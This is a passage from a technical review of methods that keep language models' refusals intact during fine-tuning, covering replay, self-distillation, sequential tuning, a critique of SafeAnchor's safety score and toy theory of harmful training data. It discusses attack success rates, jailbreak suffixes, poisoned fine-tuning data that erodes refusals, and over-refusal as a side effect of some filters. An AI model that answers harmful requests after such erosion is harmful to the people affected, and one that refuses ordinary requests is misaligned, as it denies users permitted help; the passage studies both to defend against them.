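Storing logits takes a lot of space. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the logits for 250 refusals of 100 tokens each would be 800 million numbers. Storing the refusals as text takes almost no space, and a provider can read the text, filter it and use it with any training software.

Generating examples to replay also helps when the original training data are unavailable, as they usually are for a company fine-tuning someone else's model. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), the model sees a few demonstrations and writes new prompts and answers of the same kind. Further steps refine the answers and select which to replay. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses the model to rebuild a general instruction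 dataset resembling the one its developer used, then mixes it with the new data.

Both methods aim to retain general abilities. To use them for refusals, a provider would probably have to supply the harmful prompts itself, since an aligned model may decline to invent them. The provider would also need to check the model's answers before replaying them. About half of Mistral's answers to HarmBench prompts were harmful, and replaying them unchecked would train the model to comply with harmful requests.

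### Why a model's own text should move it less

Another approach applies the same idea to the user's examples. Suppose the answers to a prompt $x$ come from a distribution $q$. The expected gradient of the training loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\sum_y \big(q(y \mid x) - p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The equation holds because the subtracted term, $\sum_y p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, is the gradient of the total probability. That probability is always 1, so the term is zero. If the current model generates the answers, which researchers call "on-policy" text, then $q = p_\theta$ and the expected gradient is zero. Individual answers still have non-zero gradients, which cancel only on average. If the answers come from something close to the model, only the difference between $q$ and $p_\theta$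 contributes to the expected gradient. A fixed set of generated answers becomes less on-policy as training changes the model.

This fits Bach and colleagues' finding that harmless examples with large gradients damaged refusals the most. They left those examples out, but the alternative is to rewrite them.

### Rewriting the user's answers

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) show the model each of the user's questions with the original answer as a reference, and ask it to write its own response. For mathematics, they keep the original answer if the model's final result is wrong. They then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers in the usual way, without any safety examples.

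They measured how often Llama-2-7b-chat refused the harmful instructions in AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model handled safely, with and without a jailbreak suffix (text added to the end of a prompt to make the model comply).

| Fine-tuning data | Direct prompts: original answers | Rewritten | With jailbreak suffix: original answers | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
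| None | 99.8 | – | 88.9 | – |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 87.1 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca | 86.5 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| Dolly | 81.7 | 96.4 | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 81.4 | 94.4 | 58.1 | 78.1 |

Rewriting helped on every dataset, most of all on Dolly. It also didn't reduce mathematics accuracy, which after training on GSM8K was 34.4% with rewritten answers and 31.9% with the originals. But it prevented less than half of the damage from GSM8K. Replay did much better on the same dataset in Alssum and colleagues' tests, though they used a different starting model and judge.

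Yang and colleagues detected safe answers crudely, by searching for typical refusal phrases. They didn't measure over-refusal, but training on the rewritten data preserved general helpfulness. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time before fine-tuning, 66.7% after training on the rewritten GSM8K answers, and 23.4% after training on the original ones. A model that refused most requests would be very unlikely to score 66.7%.

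### Generating new answers at every step

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid the problem of fixed text becoming off-policy. At each step the model answers the user's question $x$ by itself. A copy of the model that also sees a demonstration $c$ of a good answer acts as the teacher, and training reduces the divergence between the two:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\, \Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

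On a task that involves choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and 100% as the teacher, which is the same model with demonstrations in its prompt. The 100% is less impressive because the demonstration contains the answer, but Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats (a unit of information), compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations in the ordinary way. The teacher is therefore a correct training target that is closer to what the model already does.

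A model trained with this method doesn't always learn the task, however. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version the paper introduces, Gold-Conditioned Distillation. This version also uses a teacher that sees the correct answer, but it trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the dataset's answer, so the model doesn't generate text during training. The table gives accuracy on tool use and the average score on five general tests.

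| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: tool use | General tests | Qwen2.5-3B: tool use | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.6 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 64.0 | 60.8 | 59.7 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues' method | 35.1 | 66.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 |
| Gold-Conditioned Distillation | 67.0 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 59.7 |

Llama kept all of its general ability under Shenfeld and colleagues' method but got worse at the task it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's signal becomes unreliable when the model's own attempts are often wrong. Zhu and colleagues' own version learned more but retained little more than ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that training on the model's own text matters more for retention than the richer targets do. On Qwen3-8B-Base, however, Shenfeld and colleagues' method retained less than ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because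 instruction-following dropped sharply.

The five general tests cover knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and instruction-following, and none measures refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues designed their experiments around new skills and facts. Yang and colleagues' study is therefore the only one of these three studies of the user's data with direct evidence about refusals.

### When another model's safe answers make a model less safe

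Training on a stronger model's safe answers can make a model less safe if the answers are the wrong kind. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three smaller models on these answers and tested them on a separate set of multilingual prompts. On these test prompts, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time. They also tried training on only the simple refusals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

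| Model | Before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three became less safe when trained on the full set, though Llama's change was within the variation between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to answers that are close to refusals, such as careful discussions of a sensitive topic. A language model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers this way. A strong model may discuss such topics without revealing anything harmful, but a small model that imitates it may learn to engage with the request without learning the judgement behind the answer. Replaying BeaverTails examples probably damaged refusals in *DataRx*'s experiments for the same reason.

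Removing these answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, but Gemma still ended up less safe, so the answers can't be the whole explanation. All three models lost between 4 and 9 points of accuracy on GSM8K, with or without the edge cases. Zhang and colleagues point to concurrent work in which copying another model's logits did even more damage than copying its text. DER's good results therefore depend on copying the model's own earlier logits, and may not carry over to a different teacher.

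### Keeping the wording while correcting the behaviour

A provider may be able to avoid both unfamiliar text and inherited faults by having the model write its own answers under instructions to behave better. *ThinkSafe* (2026) does this for models that reason before answering. It steers a frozen copy of the model towards refusing harmful prompts, discards any answer that a safety classifier rejects, and trains the model on the rest. The method relies on the model still being able to recognise harmful requests, which a base model may not be able to do, and the classifier's accuracy limits how good the result can be.

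Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use answers the model generates during training instead of a fixed set. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, a copy of the model with extra information scores every token, but here the extra information is safety guidance. With the same data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than fixed self-generated answers or an external teacher did, with the largest gains in small models (8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion weights). The training mostly changed the early tokens, which determine whether the model complies.

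The guidance can also target over-refusal. *EOPSA* (2026) gives the teacher a hint to identify the risk in a harmful prompt and refuse completely, with constructive help only where that is safe. If the prompt is harmless, the hint is to answer directly, without refusing or adding warnings. Someone has to label each prompt as harmful or harmless first, but a provider with a safety buffer already has those labels.

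These three methods add safety training to a model, so their results don't show how well refusals would survive fine-tuning on a user's data. A provider could still use the corrected answers as replay targets. For a model like Mistral, they might lower the ASR in a way that DER can't, while using text closer to the model's own than WildJailbreak's refusals are. Testing this would require adding a condition to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment that pairs the same 500 prompts with corrected answers in the model's own words.

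## What happens when a model is fine-tuned several times in a row?

A company may fine-tune the same model repeatedly as its needs change, but most tests of safety methods stop after one round. Without protection, models usually end a longer sequence less safe than they started, and the order of the tasks can greatly affect how safe they end up. Models trained with SafeAnchor, a method designed for such sequences, appear to lose only about two points of safety per round, but SafeAnchor's safety scores don't match published results for the same models.

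### What theory predicts

Suppose a user's data pull one weight $w$ with a constant force $g$, and a penalty $\tfrac{k}{2}(w - w_{\text{anchor}})^2$ pulls it back. The weight settles at a distance $g/k$ from the anchor. After five rounds on similar data, the weight is still $g/k$ from its original value if the anchor is always the original model, but $5g/k$ away if each round uses the latest model as its anchor. Near a minimum, the increase in safety loss is proportional to the square of this distance, so it is 25 times as large with the moving anchor. If the rounds pull in unrelated directions, it is about five times as large. Methods that replay the original model's logits have an advantage because their target stays fixed.

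Gradient Projection Memory adds the main input directions of each finished task to a protected set, which leaves fewer directions in which later tasks can change the layer's weights. If every task adds 100 new directions to a layer with 4,096 inputs, none are left after 41 tasks, and the layer stops learning. Tasks that share input directions would use them up more slowly.

Four rounds seem too few for this to matter. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. One of their comparison methods was O-LoRA, which trains each task's LoRA matrices in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. With O-LoRA, all three models learned the third and fourth tasks about as well as with plain fine-tuning, or better. Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics much less well (56.6% against 67.1%), but that was only the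 second task. O-LoRA doesn't specifically protect refusals, yet it lowered the average attack success rate more than elastic weight consolidation did on every model (from 44.2% to 23.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, for example).

A round of fine-tuning can also shrink a model's safety margin without much visible damage. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier work that describes a safe model as sitting in a "basin", a region of weight space beyond whose edge refusals suddenly fail. To measure the basin's width, they moved the weights in 100 random directions and averaged how far the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 100%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this margin fell from 78.5 to 65.5 points after training on Dolly examples with moderate gradients, while the ASR without these random shifts rose only from 2.1% to 5.8%. A second round would therefore start closer to the edge, although random directions may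 be a poor guide to where fine-tuning moves the weights.

### Six orders of the same three tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each task when they used no replay or other protection. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

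| Task order | Mistral-7B: task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Llama-3-8B: task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
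| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

Every fine-tuning order left both models less safe than at the start, with a mean final attack success rate (ASR) of 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. Gemma-2-9B-IT was much less affected, and its ASR rose from 2.1% to a mean of 8.5%. Replaying written answers together with the original logits kept Mistral's final ASR below 9% in every order.

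More than half of the increase in Llama's mean attack success rate (ASR) came from the first task. The rate rose from 5.8% before fine-tuning to 23.2% after one task, 29.7% after two and 33.5% after three. Training on code last lowered the ASR in all four cases, by up to 15 points, although training on code first raised Llama's to 30.4%. Each task seems to partly replace the previous task's effect. However, the lower ASR may not mean that refusals came back, because a model that has just learned to complete code might instead give answers too garbled for the judge to count as harmful.

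Fine-tuning on science questions raised Llama's ASR much more when it came later in the sequence. The rise was 4.6 points when science questions were the first task, about 7 on average when they were second, and about 17 when they were third, which left the ASR at a mean of 47.7%. This pattern is consistent with a shrinking safety margin. Mistral's ASR rose less later in the sequence, perhaps because the model was already answering most harmful prompts. Most of these results come from single runs, but three repeats of the first task order varied by only a few points.

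A sequence of similar tasks also weakens refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned models on 5,000 code examples split into three rounds, which raised the ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A single round on 5,000 code examples, with the same total number of updates, raised it by 7.1 and 24.6 points. Splitting the training more than doubled the increase on Mistral but made little difference on Llama. Each split sequence was run only once, so these results don't settle whether the number of rounds matters apart from the amount of training.

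They also filtered each round's finished update with SafeLoRA in three of the orders. On Llama, this lowered the mean final ASR from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on the harder test set rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the filter didn't help at its default threshold, where ASR was 72.4% with it and 69.6% without it. Projecting every update, instead of only those that fitted the safety subspace poorly, lowered Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4% in one order. They didn't measure how well the filtered models retained the user's tasks.

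Task order also mattered in Bach and colleagues' experiments. With elastic weight consolidation, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 40.2% in their main order, but 15.5% and 12.8% in two other orders that rearranged the last three tasks. Leaving out large-gradient examples gave 18.3%, 1.0% and 0.8% in the same three orders. A method's result on one sequence is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, even when both contain the same data.

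### How SafeAnchor works

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine several of the ideas already discussed and apply them again in every round:

1. Compute the gradients of 500 safety examples from BeaverTails, covering both refusals and helpful answers. For each LoRA layer, build the empirical Fisher matrix $F$ from them and keep its strongest eigenvectors until they account for 90% of the total. This takes about eight directions per layer.
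2. During the user's training, weaken the part of the user gradient $g$ that lies along these directions.
3. Add an output-matching loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the model from before this round, measured on the safety prompts. Its gradient bypasses the projection.
4. After the round, test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original rate, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the user's data.
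5. Recompute the safety directions and merge them with the old ones.

The projection in step 2 is

$$\hat{g} = (I - VV^{\top})\,g + \alpha\, VV^{\top} g, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(F)\right),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the protected directions, $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the eigenvalues add up to 2 or more, $\alpha$ is zero and the projection removes the protected part completely. If they add up to 0.5, three quarters of it gets through. The aim is to leave more room for learning in layers that matter less for safety.

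Like elastic weight consolidation, this rule may protect confident refusals too weakly. These refusals add little to $\mathrm{tr}(F)$, so a layer they depend on could get an $\alpha$ close to 1.

Merging in step 5 keeps the protected subspace from growing and filling the available space, but it gradually loses old directions. Suppose an old direction $u$ and its updated version $v$ have a cosine of 0.9. Singular value decomposition gives one direction midway between them, with 95% of their total squared length, and another along their difference, with 5%. A 90% threshold keeps the first and drops the second. The merged direction still protects 95% of the squared length of each original direction, but the oldest directions can fade as more rounds follow. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's runs, the mean cosine between successive sets of directions was 0.87 to 0.91, and the number of directions stayed near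 eight.

Two other choices could weaken protection over many rounds. The output-matching loss anchors each round to the previous round's model, which could let drift accumulate as it does in the one-weight example. Each round also starts with new LoRA matrices, so the same direction can represent different changes to the model in different rounds, but the algorithm merges old and new directions without converting between them.

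### SafeAnchor's results

Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and code data, with 5,000 examples in each round. The table gives averages over five runs. The task score is the average across medical, legal and coding tests. Higher is better for both scores.

| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
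| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The comparison leaves out Dark Experience Replay, which did well in Alssum and colleagues' tests. The version with 10% safety data is a weak substitute for replay because its examples came from BeaverTails. In *DataRx*'s experiments, random examples from that dataset made a model less safe.

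After two more rounds of fine-tuning, on finance and science, plain LoRA's safety score fell to 24.9, SafeGrad's to 54.3 and SafeAnchor's to 81.6. SafeAnchor's losses accumulated slowly, at 1.6 to 2.7 points per round. If it kept losing about two points per round, it would score about 72 after ten rounds. Its task score after five rounds was slightly higher than plain LoRA's (58.9 against 57.8), so there was no sign that the protected directions had left too little capacity for learning new tasks.

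The ablation adds one part at a time.

| Version | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Directions found but not used | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| With full projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| With relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With output matching | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With probe and replay (SafeAnchor) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| SafeAnchor without updating the directions | 80.1 | 61.0 |

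Projection accounts for most of the gain. Replay had little chance to help because the probe triggered it only three times in 15 rounds. Updating the directions contributed 5.1 points, which fits the evidence that safety directions rotate during training. But the ablation always adds output matching and replay on top of projection, so it can't show how well they would have worked without it.

One step of the ablation relaxed the projection, and the safety score rose by 2.8 points. This is odd because relaxing the projection lets more of the user gradient through along the safety directions, which should leave safety unchanged or lower it. In a separate test, protecting more directions raised the score, as expected.

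Task order also mattered much less here than in the other experiments. Plain LoRA's safety score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of the three tasks, whereas Llama's final ASR in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. This difference is another reason to check what the safety score measures, although the results don't contradict each other because the tasks and models differ.

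### Does the safety score add up?

Guo, Wu and Yiu define the score as an average of three percentages:

$$\text{Safety} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{refusal rate} + \text{TruthfulQA} + (100 - \text{bias})\right).$$

The refusal rate comes from 200 harmful prompts in HarmBench. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the bias score comes from BBQ, a set of questions about social groups.

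For the average to be 91.4, the three parts must add up to 274.2, so even a model that refused every harmful prompt and showed no bias would need a TruthfulQA score of at least 74.2. Published figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat are far lower. Meta's model card, reproduced in Mintlify's *Model Details*, gives 57.0% for answers that are both truthful and informative. *TruthFlow* (2025) reports 44.6% on that measure, 49.4% for truthfulness alone and 49.5% on a multiple-choice version. With Meta's figure, the highest possible safety score is 85.7, well below the reported starting value.

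The size of the losses is also hard to explain. Refusals are one of three equal parts of the average, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33.3 points. Plain LoRA lost 47.8 in three rounds, so truthfulness and bias must have worsened a great deal too. After five rounds, the three parts add up to 74.7. Guo, Wu and Yiu say the decline slowed because refusals were approaching a floor of about 20%. If TruthfulQA was about 40%, in line with the averages of 38% to 43% that Bach and colleagues measured in their sequences, about 15 points would be left for the bias part, which means a bias score of about 85 out of 100. It seems very unlikely that training on medicine, law, code, finance and science would make a model that biased.

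The numbers make more sense if the "safety score" is a refusal rate. A decline from 91.4 to 24.9 would then fit a floor of 20. This reading would also explain why the paper calculates the replay trigger as 95% of 91.4, or 86.8, although the method is supposed to base the trigger on the refusal rate on the probe prompts.

This reading still doesn't explain why the runs' reported average after the third round is 85.2. Every run that fell below the trigger level of 86.8 recovered to above it after replay, so all the runs should have ended the round above 86.8. The probe and the final test may have used different prompts, but then both sets of prompts would need to have had exactly the same starting value.

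Guo, Wu and Yiu report an average starting score of 88.7 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. *TruthFlow* gives version 0.2 of that model a truthfulness score of 75.3%, so the average is possible only if the model refuses at least 91% of harmful prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the same version gave harmful responses to 52.1% of HarmBench prompts, which means it refused at most 47.9%. Guo, Wu and Yiu used a different judge and may have used a different version, which they don't specify, but those differences would have to account for a gap of more than 40 points.

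SafeAnchor may still protect refusals better than the methods it was compared with, since the same scoring presumably applied to all of them. To support the claim that it retains 93% of a model's original safety, the comparison would need separate scores for refusal, truthfulness and bias, and ideally a test of over-refusal. It includes neither the separate scores nor the test.

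## Why do the methods weaken when the training data oppose refusal?

Most guarantees against forgetting assume that a single setting of the weights can do well on every task. Harmless user data seem to fit this assumption reasonably well. Examples that comply with harmful requests break it, because a model can't both refuse a kind of request and answer it. The outcome then depends on how strongly the method favours safety relative to the influence of the harmful examples. When Yi and colleagues raised the fraction of harmful examples from 5% to 25%, the attack success rate (ASR) with SafeInstr rose from 3.1% to 37.5%, while SafeGrad's stayed at about 4%.

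### What the guarantees assume

*The Ideal Continual Learner* states the assumption most plainly. If $\mathcal{G}_t$ is the set of all weights that minimise the loss on task $t$, then

$$\mathcal{G}_1 \cap \mathcal{G}_2 \cap \dots \cap \mathcal{G}_T \neq \varnothing.$$

The paper analyses an idealised learner that finds every solution to task 1, then keeps only those that do best on task 2, and so on. If a shared solution exists, this learner solves every task and never forgets. In that case, minimising a weighted sum of all the task losses gives the same solutions for any positive weights. So if safety and the user's task are compatible, the weight on safety shouldn't affect which solutions are best, only how training reaches them.

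Nobody can compute the full set of solutions for a large network. For linear regression, though, the paper shows that orthogonal gradient descent reaches a point that is best for the new task among all the points that solve the old tasks.

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study a linear model that learns tasks one after another with no protection against forgetting, assuming that one set of weights fits every task. Training on each task moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it perfectly. Principal angles measure how far apart two sets of directions point. With two tasks, the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the tasks' inputs is 0° or 90°. At angles in between, it can forget, and after one pass the most forgetting is possible at 45°.

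A shared solution doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Evron and colleagues construct long sequences of compatible tasks in which the model forgets almost everything. But if the tasks repeat, in a fixed cycle or at random, the worst possible forgetting shrinks towards zero. This is encouraging for methods that alternate between safety data and user data, as long as the two are compatible.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what a learner would need in order to avoid forgetting on any sequence of tasks. They allow any criterion for success, such as a loss below some limit $\varepsilon$. Each task then has a set of acceptable weights, and the learner has to stay where all the sets so far overlap. They prove two things about such a learner:

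- It has to solve an NP-hard problem, meaning one at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. This is true even for linear models with a limit on the prediction error.
- Under mild conditions it needs "perfect memory". It must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every kind of solution that earlier tasks haven't ruled out.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* avoids it by assuming that an overlap exists. The memory result is more useful here, because Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replay tends to work better than penalties on weight changes. Stored examples roughly preserve the information about which weights are acceptable, whereas a penalty relies on a strong and usually wrong assumption about where the acceptable sets overlap.

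When the training data are harmless, the experiments on refusals suggest that one set of weights can work almost as well for both refusals and the user's task. In Alssum and colleagues' runs, Dark Experience Replay (DER) kept nearly all refusals with little loss of performance on the user's task.

### An example with two weights

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, starts at $(0, 0)$. Its safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, so it is safe whenever $a = 0$. A harmless task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$, which is lowest at $b = 1$. Both losses are zero at $(0, 1)$, and plain fine-tuning goes straight there.

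Harmful examples have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1$. No value of $a$ is both 0 and 1, so these examples share no minimum with the safety loss. If a fraction $p$ of the user's data is harmful and the provider replays safety examples with weight $w$, training minimises

$$\frac{1-p}{2}(b-1)^2 + \frac{p}{2}(a-1)^2 + \frac{w}{2}a^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $p(a-1) + wa = 0$, so training settles at

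$$a = \frac{p}{p+w}, \qquad b = 1.$$

| Harmful fraction | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Every positive $w$ gives the same answer when there is no harmful data, by the theorem about weighted sums, but once there is some, the outcome depends on $w$. To keep $a$ at 0.1 or below, the provider needs $w \ge 9p$, which is 0.45 when the harmful fraction $p$ is 5% and 2.25 when it is 25%. The provider usually doesn't know $p$, so it can't calculate this minimum exactly.

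Without protection, $a$ ends at 1 for any harmful fraction above zero. A smaller fraction only makes it take longer.

The example also shows how much the theorems depend on their assumption that one model can fit both tasks. In linear regression terms, the safety data and the harmful data have the same input but different labels, so the angle between them is 0°. Evron and colleagues' theorem guarantees no forgetting at that angle, but only if the assumption holds. Here no model can fit both labels, and training on the harmful data completely undoes the safety training. Alternating between the two tasks doesn't help, because $a$ then switches between 0 and 1.

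With a loose enough criterion, one model could succeed on both tasks. At $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$ both losses are 0.125, so a limit of 0.125 would count the model as successful on both. Such a limit is no use to a provider, because a provider doesn't want a model that half complies.

### When refusing to learn is the right answer

Unlike replay, projection keeps the model at $a = 0$ in this example however large the harmful fraction is, provided it removes all movement along $a$. The model still reaches $b = 1$, so it learns the harmless part of the data and none of the harmful part.

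*The Ideal Continual Learner* describes the same behaviour as a failure. If two tasks have parallel sets of solutions with none in common, its idealised learner and the projection methods it covers keep to the solutions for task 1 and can't reach those for task 2. The paper calls such methods "obsessed with the past". This is a fault in ordinary continual learning, where the new task is supposed to matter as much as the old one, but it is the right behaviour for a provider that wants to keep refusals.

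Methods that give similar results on compatible tasks can give different results on incompatible ones. Replay trains the model towards a compromise between the old and new tasks, while strict projection gives the old task absolute priority. Projection should therefore do better than replay on poisoned data. SafeGrad's results fit this prediction, but A-GEM, which also uses projection, protected refusals much less well than the replay method DER when a tenth of the data was harmful.

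The prediction holds only if projection protects every direction that refusals depend on. Suppose the model has a third weight, $c$, and can fit the harmful examples with either $a$ or $c$, so that their loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + c - 1)^2$. The stored refusals depend only on $a$. Refusals of other harmful requests, which the provider didn't store, depend on $c$ and have loss $\tfrac{1}{2}c^2$.

Plain fine-tuning moves both weights equally and stops at $a = c = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Projection holds $a$ at 0, so $c$ has to go to 1. This fully preserves the stored refusals, but the loss on the other refusals is 0.5, four times the loss under plain fine-tuning. Replay ends at the same point as projection if it runs for long enough.

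In this version the training data do have a shared solution. The model can refuse every stored request and answer every harmful request in the user's data, because the two sets contain different requests. A network with billions of weights can probably memorise a few hundred of each. The guarantees against forgetting would then apply, but the model would still be unsafe on new prompts.

*The Ideal Continual Learner* does separate the two cases. It makes one assumption about the training examples and another about the distributions they come from, and notes that neither generally implies the other. To connect them, it bounds the gap between the loss on $m$ examples and the expected loss on new ones. But the bound is useful only if $m$ is much larger than $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. For a single rank-8 LoRA pair with 65,536 weights, $n \log n$ is about 730,000, so the bound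 guarantees nothing with 250 stored refusals.

I think the three-weight example is a warning about the worst case, though. SafeGrad's low ASR was measured on prompts it didn't train on, so the harmful data can't have moved all the damage to new requests. Yi and colleagues took their stored safety examples and test prompts from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails, so the stored examples probably covered the test well. Alssum and colleagues tested A-GEM on prompts from different datasets than its buffer, which may partly explain why it did worse.

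### From 5% to 25% harmful data

Yi and colleagues repeated their film-review runs with Gemma-3-4B-IT, using five different fractions of harmful training data, and the table gives the ASR for each. BESA and PTST aren't continual-learning methods. BESA trains the model to behave safely when a secret trigger appears, and the provider then adds the trigger to every user's prompt. PTST fine-tunes the model without a safety instruction and adds the instruction afterwards.

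| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The rows for plain fine-tuning, SafeInstr and SafeGrad look roughly like the two-weight example. Plain fine-tuning has nothing to pull the model back, so it does nearly all its damage by 10% and then levels off. SafeInstr reaches a compromise that gets worse with every step. SafeGrad hardly changes, because it removes the conflicting part of the user gradient.

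The example doesn't reproduce SafeInstr's numbers. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 user examples corresponds to $w = 0.1$, which gives $a = 0.33$ at 5% harmful data and 0.71 at 25%. SafeInstr's ASR was 9% of plain fine-tuning's at 5% harmful data and 70% of it at 25%. The close match at 25% is probably luck, because $a$ is a weight, not a rate of harmful answers. The gap at 5% makes sense if the model keeps refusing a prompt until the margin of refusal over compliance reaches zero. In that case, the weights can move part of the way towards compliance before the model answers many harmful prompts.

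Yi and colleagues also tracked the ASR during training. SafeInstr and Lisa kept it low throughout with 5% harmful data, but with 25% it rose steadily. A provider that tested the model only early in training would therefore have seen a much safer model than the one it ended up with.

Task performance doesn't show the loss of safety either. Accuracy on the reviews was between 92.5% and 94.5% for every method at every harmful fraction. Huang and colleagues also found similar accuracy at every harmful fraction in plain fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on reviews, although the loss on their safety data rose with the harmful fraction. In the two-weight example, $b$ reaches 1 for every $p$ below 100%, so performance on the harmless task can't show what has happened to $a$.

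### Dark Experience Replay and Learning without Forgetting

Alssum and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples up to 30% in their mathematics runs with Llama 2 7B, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
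| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

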